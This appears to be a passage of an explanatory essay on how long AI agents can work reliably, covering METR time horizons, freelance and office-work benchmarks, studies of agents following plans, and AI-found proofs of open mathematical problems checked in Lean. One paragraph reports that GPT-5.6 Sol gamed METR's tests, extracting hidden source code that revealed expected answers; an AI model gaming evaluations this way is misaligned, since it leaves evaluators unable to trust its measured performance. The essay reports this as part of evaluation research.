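Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the odds of success, and β controls how quickly they fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. Ward and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve for models answering without written reasoning.

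METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, but the human times come from people new to the project. When contractors and regular maintainers fixed the same problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

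### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Putting this into the formula gives

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β).

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5 the ratio is 5.5, which makes β about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

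Accumulated errors explain part of the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons. If its risk of a fatal mistake were the same for every minute of human work a task requires, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The measured figure is lower because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance of success at the 50% horizon therefore varies from task to task. Many tasks of that length contain something the agent can't do, and running it again won't help. The success rate reaches 80% only on tasks so short that few of them contain such an obstacle.

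### From two hours to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more often with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. The length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has since grown quickly.

| Model | METR's measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
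| GPT-2 | 2025, in retrospect | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), also a METR researcher, who warns against taking it literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information.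 That report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with seven months for 2019 to early 2025. Astra probably manages only 15 to 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, and METR began to label any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also started to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. An earlier change of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

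Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

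*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

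The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

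### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least equally good, whereas computer programs score METR's older tasks. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

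Astra's result is low for a model with a time horizon of a working week. Half of the projects took the freelancer less than about 12 hours, so Astra should have completed most of them if they had been like METR's tasks.

Nearly half of the rejected work in the failed projects of 2025 was of poor quality, and over a third was incomplete. Some files were corrupted or unusable, and some parts didn't match, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. A client would notice most of these faults on opening the files. Automated tests can show a programmer that a function is broken, but an agent that has made a video has to watch it, see what is wrong and decide that it isn't finished. The failures that remain at 41% may be of a different kind.

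Companies' own measurements also fall well short of the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The ratios in this comparison imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. But the two measures cover different kinds of work. If more than a fifth of an office's tasks are impossible as stated, no model can complete 80% of them, however short they are.

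In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Plans that agents state and don't follow

A project can fail because the plan was bad or because the agent carried it out badly. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: the simulated household ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source software.

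In the first setup, the agent acted one step at a time, in the style of ReAct. In the second, it first wrote a plan, which stayed in the prompt while it acted the same way. In the third, a program controlled the order of work according to the type of plan. It could hold the agent to a fixed plan or let it revise the remaining steps after each result. In a hierarchical plan, one component divided the task into subgoals and assigned them to workers. In a search, the agent carried out several complete plans, and a judge picked the best result.

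When the plan was only in the prompt, agents often departed from it. They carried out every step in the stated order in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed half of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven.

This measure is strict, since one skipped step counts as a failure even if the agent had good reason to skip it. It is also noisy, because two people who checked a sample of runs agreed only modestly on whether the agent had followed its plan (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The effect on success, shown in the table as the share of tasks solved, is easier to interpret.

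| Setup | ALFWorld: DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma | SWE-bench: DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 54% | 11% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48% | 54% | 15% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% | 55% | 52% | 37% | 30% | 25% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63% | 66% | 55% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Hierarchical plan | 84% | 71% | 60% | 44% | 33% | 29% |
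| Search | 92% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 21% |

Writing a plan made little difference by itself. Requiring Gemma to follow one more than tripled its success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks, and the hierarchical setup did better than a plan in the prompt in every comparison. Revising the plan helped all three models on the household tasks, but it helped only DeepSeek on software bugs, where the other two did better with a fixed plan. Replanning can therefore hurt performance if the model revises badly.

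Search had an advantage because it made several attempts, so Oota and colleagues also ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same judge choose among the attempts. Search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points.

The plans usually looked good. On ALFWorld, a judge model rated DeepSeek's unenforced plans 2.84 out of 3 on average, yet the agent solved fewer than half of the tasks. Its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but led to far more successes. On individual tasks, plan ratings hardly correlated with success. The judge was a fairly small model, Gemma-4-26B, and may have given high scores to plans that merely sounded sensible, an early problem in planning research.

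The agents did have one weakness in planning itself. When they could choose which type of plan to use, their choices suited the individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. The models seem to have relied mostly on default preferences for this top-level decision.

### Good plans and failed clicks

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave small models human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites, so the agents didn't have to plan the tasks themselves. Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. A language model judged success, and the researchers agreed with it in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

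GPT-5 nano's own plain-English plans left out only 4% of the steps in the human plans, but they often split one step into several and added unnecessary ones. They averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with three in the human plans. When the model had to write its plans in PDDL, they became shorter and closer to the human ones, and worked almost as well.

Most of the trouble came in turning subgoals into clicks. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. In one task, it had to find the current deals at an amusement park called Great Escape. Its plan was reasonable: open the deals section, select the park and read off the deals. But it couldn't select the park from the menu, and it made the same unsuccessful choice three times.

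An agent that could replan would have looked for another route to the page. Aghzal and colleagues let the agent replan once after a failure, which substantially improved its success. The new plans were less like the human plans than the first ones had been, but the agent could carry out more of their steps because it had now seen how the site worked. The resemblance may have dropped partly because the instructions told the model to leave out steps it had already completed.

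Thus, in both studies, most failures occurred in individual steps rather than in the overall plan, at least for small models. Larger but older models failed differently. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
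| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The two columns cover different tasks, because o1 failed mainly on harder ones. Still, o1 had largely stopped repeating itself the way GPT-5 nano did with the menu. Its most common fault was giving up too early. This is a failure of top-level reasoning, because the agent has to judge whether it can get past an obstacle and whether what it has is good enough. The incomplete freelance projects may have failed for the same reason.

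### Long tasks with little lookahead

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

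Task length also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent must plan. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. But a chain of repairs still counts as long. Suppose a program has 30 faults, and each appears only after the programmer fixes the previous one. The work can't be divided among 30 people, yet it requires no more foresight than fixing one fault. The agent needs to track the current state accurately, keep a record of what it has tried, and persist.

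Short-sighted choices are also easier to correct in software than in most other work. Wang and colleagues' argument against greedy agents depends on traps, which are actions the agent can't undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, and tests show within minutes whether a change has worked, so an agent can replace much of its lookahead with trial and error. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks without such clear feedback.

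Some software decisions need foresight. A company may discover only months after designing its customer database that the design can't handle customers with two addresses, when hundreds of other programs already depend on it. METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, so it would give the same rating to 30 hours of successive repairs and to 30 hours of work that depends on a choice made in the first hour. A test of planning could compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how late a bad early decision shows up.

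## Open mathematical problems: long reasoning with a proof checker

A system that works on an open mathematical problem cannot know in advance how long the proof will be, or whether there is one. But a program can check a finished proof exactly, which is rarely possible for finished software. By late 2026, AI systems were settling famous open problems so quickly that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt "like last week's news" to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

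One of these problems was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof.

### A dial and its switches

In Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company compares a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each switch is a bit, 0 or 1. Each group of at most d switches adds its own amount to the reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The number d is the polynomial's degree. The company's example has four switches:

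f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a switch is the average, over all settings, of the squared change in the reading when someone flips it. Switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switch 1 changes the reading only when switch 2 is on, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The same is true of switch 2, which changes the reading only when switch 1 is on.

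Let v be the variance of the reading and n the number of switches. Some switch must have an influence of at least 4v/n, which is easy to prove but almost useless when n is a million. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that some switch has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, whatever n is. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that some switch has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷.

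The conjecture matters for quantum computing because of a 1998 result that if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) describes how an ordinary computer can estimate this probability. The computer reads an influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until no bit has much influence and the polynomial is nearly constant.

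The theorem guarantees that this greedy method works. The influences of all the bits add up to at most d. Reading a bit removes its influence from the total and leaves the others unchanged on average. If the computer stops once the variance is below ε, every bit it reads has an influence of at least (ε/d)⁷, so it needs at most d⁸/ε⁷ reads on average, which is a fixed power of T. A quantum computer therefore can't save exponentially many reads on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. It can still do so when the input has a special pattern, as in Shor's method for factoring large numbers. The theorem concerns only reads, not total computing time, as Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

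### Up to the third day

Physical Superintelligence ran its research system on its own infrastructure, using many instances of an Anthropic model that is not public. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted it. The company then had the system work on related problems, and it improved the original result twice while doing so.

Little is public about how the system spent those days. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system analysed known results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate reasoning, but that would describe almost any system of this kind. Aaronson heard about the proof from the company weeks before the announcement but did not know how much the company's scaffold had contributed. The main idea could have come from a single chain of thought or from software that compared many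 attempts.

Turturean calls the proof elementary, with steps inspired by the work of others. The company says the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others. Four specialists who studied it told the company that it brings together several lines of research "in a rather magical way". The system evidently combined known tools in a new way. It can't have retrieved the proof from its training data, as Kambhampati suspected early models did with Blocksworld plans, because no proof existed. But a finished proof contains only the approach that worked, so it doesn't show how many others the system tried or how it chose among them.

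### The certificate and the readers

In Lean, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A component called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. Swayne reports that the kernel checked both the main theorem and its formulation of the original conjecture.

An earlier attempt shows why checking proofs in Lean is valuable. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the conjecture, and Aaronson (2019) wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear". The proof turned out to be wrong, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

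Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so people have to read the definitions. Turturean's sharpest bound is c·v^(5/2)/d⁶ (for readings between −1 and 1), where c is the same number for every polynomial. If the formal statement had allowed c to depend on n, the easy bound of 4v/n would have been enough to prove it, and Lean would have correctly accepted a nearly worthless theorem. According to InternetUA, the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, and Jim Halverson, who led the project with Turturean, checked the proof.

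The gap between a formal statement and its meaning is wider in physics. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes agents that translated 505 of 509 items from a quantum mechanics textbook into Lean and corrected 24 errors in the book. The formal version had to capture the physical meaning of the text as well as be mathematically correct.

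Human readers can also explain why a theorem is true. The four specialists, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in August, used Anthropic's public models to help understand the full proof. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), organises the proof into four main steps and gives weaker bounds to make the ideas clearer. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) followed the same month.

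A proof checker can certify a proof long before anyone understands it. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, some with Lean certificates, but Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for her whole career. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without help from AI.

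### Lemmas as subgoals

Searching for a proof resembles planning a route. The state is what the solver has proved so far, an action is a new inference, and the goal is to prove the theorem. Lemmas, which are intermediate results, serve as subgoals, and a typical plan is a list of lemmas that together would imply the theorem.

Lean can check such a plan before anyone carries it out. The solver states the lemmas, writes "sorry" in place of each missing proof, and has Lean confirm that the theorem would follow from them. The solver then has to replace every "sorry" with a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in which Claude proved thousands of theorems and left none of these placeholders. Mathematicians had found a proof of Fermat's theorem in the 1990s, so Claude did not have to discover the overall route by itself.

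With an open problem, some of the lemmas in the plan may be false. Suppose a plan needs lemmas A, B and C, and the system has proved A and C but keeps failing to prove B. It can try again, change B and adjust the rest of the argument, or abandon the plan. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) warns that agents tend to keep patching their original plan, adding conditions until the argument is hard to follow. It proposes having some agents look for counterexamples to the key steps early on.

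Searching for counterexamples before making a full attempt can save a lot of time. Suppose there are ten possible routes, only one works, and a full attempt takes 20 hours. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average, or 110 hours. Now suppose that a one-hour search for counterexamples on each route rules out six of the nine bad ones. The searches take 10 hours, and finding the good route among the remaining four takes 2.5 attempts on average, or 50 hours, for a total of 60 hours.

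Several systems build such decisions into their software. In *EULER* (2026), a controller keeps a pool of routes and records the known test that could rule each one out with the least work. It changes a route's budget only in response to test results or other checkable evidence, so an agent can't get more time just by reporting progress. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a prover that backtracks from a failure to the nearest point whose proved results don't depend on it, so it discards as little work as possible. *ProofCouncil* (2026) presents a system that revises a proof until it accepts one or runs out of rounds, money or time.

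### How a checker changes the arithmetic

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never write a 1,000-step proof without an error, just as it would almost never finish the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. If a program checks only complete drafts, the model needs about 23,000 of them on average, or 23 million steps. If the program checks each step as the model writes it, and the model retries any step that fails, errors don't accumulate and the model needs only about 1,010 steps on average.

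A checker also makes rare successes useful. Suppose one step needs an unusual idea, and the model has a 2% chance of finding it on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.98ᵏ,

which is 64% after 50 attempts and 98% after 200. In those 200 attempts, the model would produce about four correct answers and 196 wrong ones. A majority vote, like the one MAKER used for the Tower of Hanoi, could easily choose a wrong answer. With a checker, the right answer only has to appear once.

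This depends on the checker almost never accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the reviewer accepts those 20 and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't lower that percentage.

If the model makes the same mistake every time, 200 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. If the lemma is false, every attempt will fail. Lean's rejections show only that particular proofs fail, not that the lemma is false, so the solver has to judge when to give up on it.

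### Agents and a mathematician

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from a project where the number theorist Carlo Pagano worked with teams of agents. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but larger number systems can allow more than one factorization. With the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements for which five copies add up to zero. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for systems built on the square root of a negative number, the 5-torsion has an average size of 2. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average was bounded.

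新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the work. A system called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, first showed that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, and then that it is bounded. After the researchers pushed it to look for the exact value, it proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2.

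Its main idea was to pair each element x with a second element y and replace the condition 5x = 0 with two simpler ones, y = 2x and 2y = −x. Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, which is the original condition. This made the problem look more like the solved case of 3, but it left error terms that were hard to control. Cogentic dealt with them in a much later step, using ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The value of the new conditions depended on that step, and it isn't known whether the system had planned it when choosing them or found it only after getting stuck.

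In each round, Cogentic's orchestrator split the problem into several directions and assigned them to provers that worked in parallel. Some reviewers criticised each draft, and others compared drafts to find shared errors. They treated every step as wrong and every citation as fake until they had confirmed it. If a draft failed, the system saved any lemmas that survived review to a permanent ledger, which also listed dead ends. The orchestrator managed effort and left the mathematical ideas to the provers. It was not allowed to guess the answer or favour a route on mathematical grounds.

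Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind describes all this as the system's work under Pagano's guidance. But 新智元 reports that Pagano grasped the central idea only after Cogentic had completed the proof. Both accounts can be true if Pagano guided which result to pursue but not how to prove it. His clearest mathematical contribution came after the proof, when he generalised the idea to all odd primes and gave the generalisation to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to improve a bound for 7.

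Cogentic translated the main theorems into Lean only after it had finished the proof in ordinary mathematical language. During the search, AI reviewers did the filtering, so mistakes could in principle have passed from one round to the next. Lean was used to confirm that none remained in the final proof.

Cogentic can also work without a mathematician once people supply the problem statements. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers, 274 pages in all, that the system produced this way, as 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One of them gives a factoring method that is faster, in theory, than any that mathematicians had been able to prove since 1992.

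### Unpublished failures and goals without a checker

These proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can keep up top-level reasoning for days. The Cohen–Lenstra proof is 191 pages long, and producing it required finding the right lemmas, dropping the routes that failed and combining the results. In Cogentic, the models and the software around them did this together. The proofs are weaker evidence about how efficiently the systems choose what to try, because companies often don't publish their failed runs or total computation. If a system has a 2% chance of solving each open problem, a company that runs it on 500 of them can expect to announce about ten proofs. A system that chose its routes much better could produce the same number from 20 problems. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's 372 results and assumed that the company had tried it;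 if so, nothing is known about that failed run.

Few goals outside mathematics and some kinds of software have an exact checker. Even in mathematics, experts can disagree about a proof that nobody has formalised. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier DeepMind agent solved six of ten research problems according to most of the experts who judged its solutions, though they disagreed about one of the six.

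In computational research more broadly, *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) finds that fully autonomous agents consider a narrow range of ideas and tend toward "myopic hill-climbing", making whatever change improves the current result. The physicist John Sous saw related problems when using agents on hard research questions for a week at a time (*Is Physics Dead?*, 2026). The agents forgot results they had already established and often struggled to find the next meaningful step, even when they knew the mechanics. Sous thinks the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter, and Lean can't check that decision.
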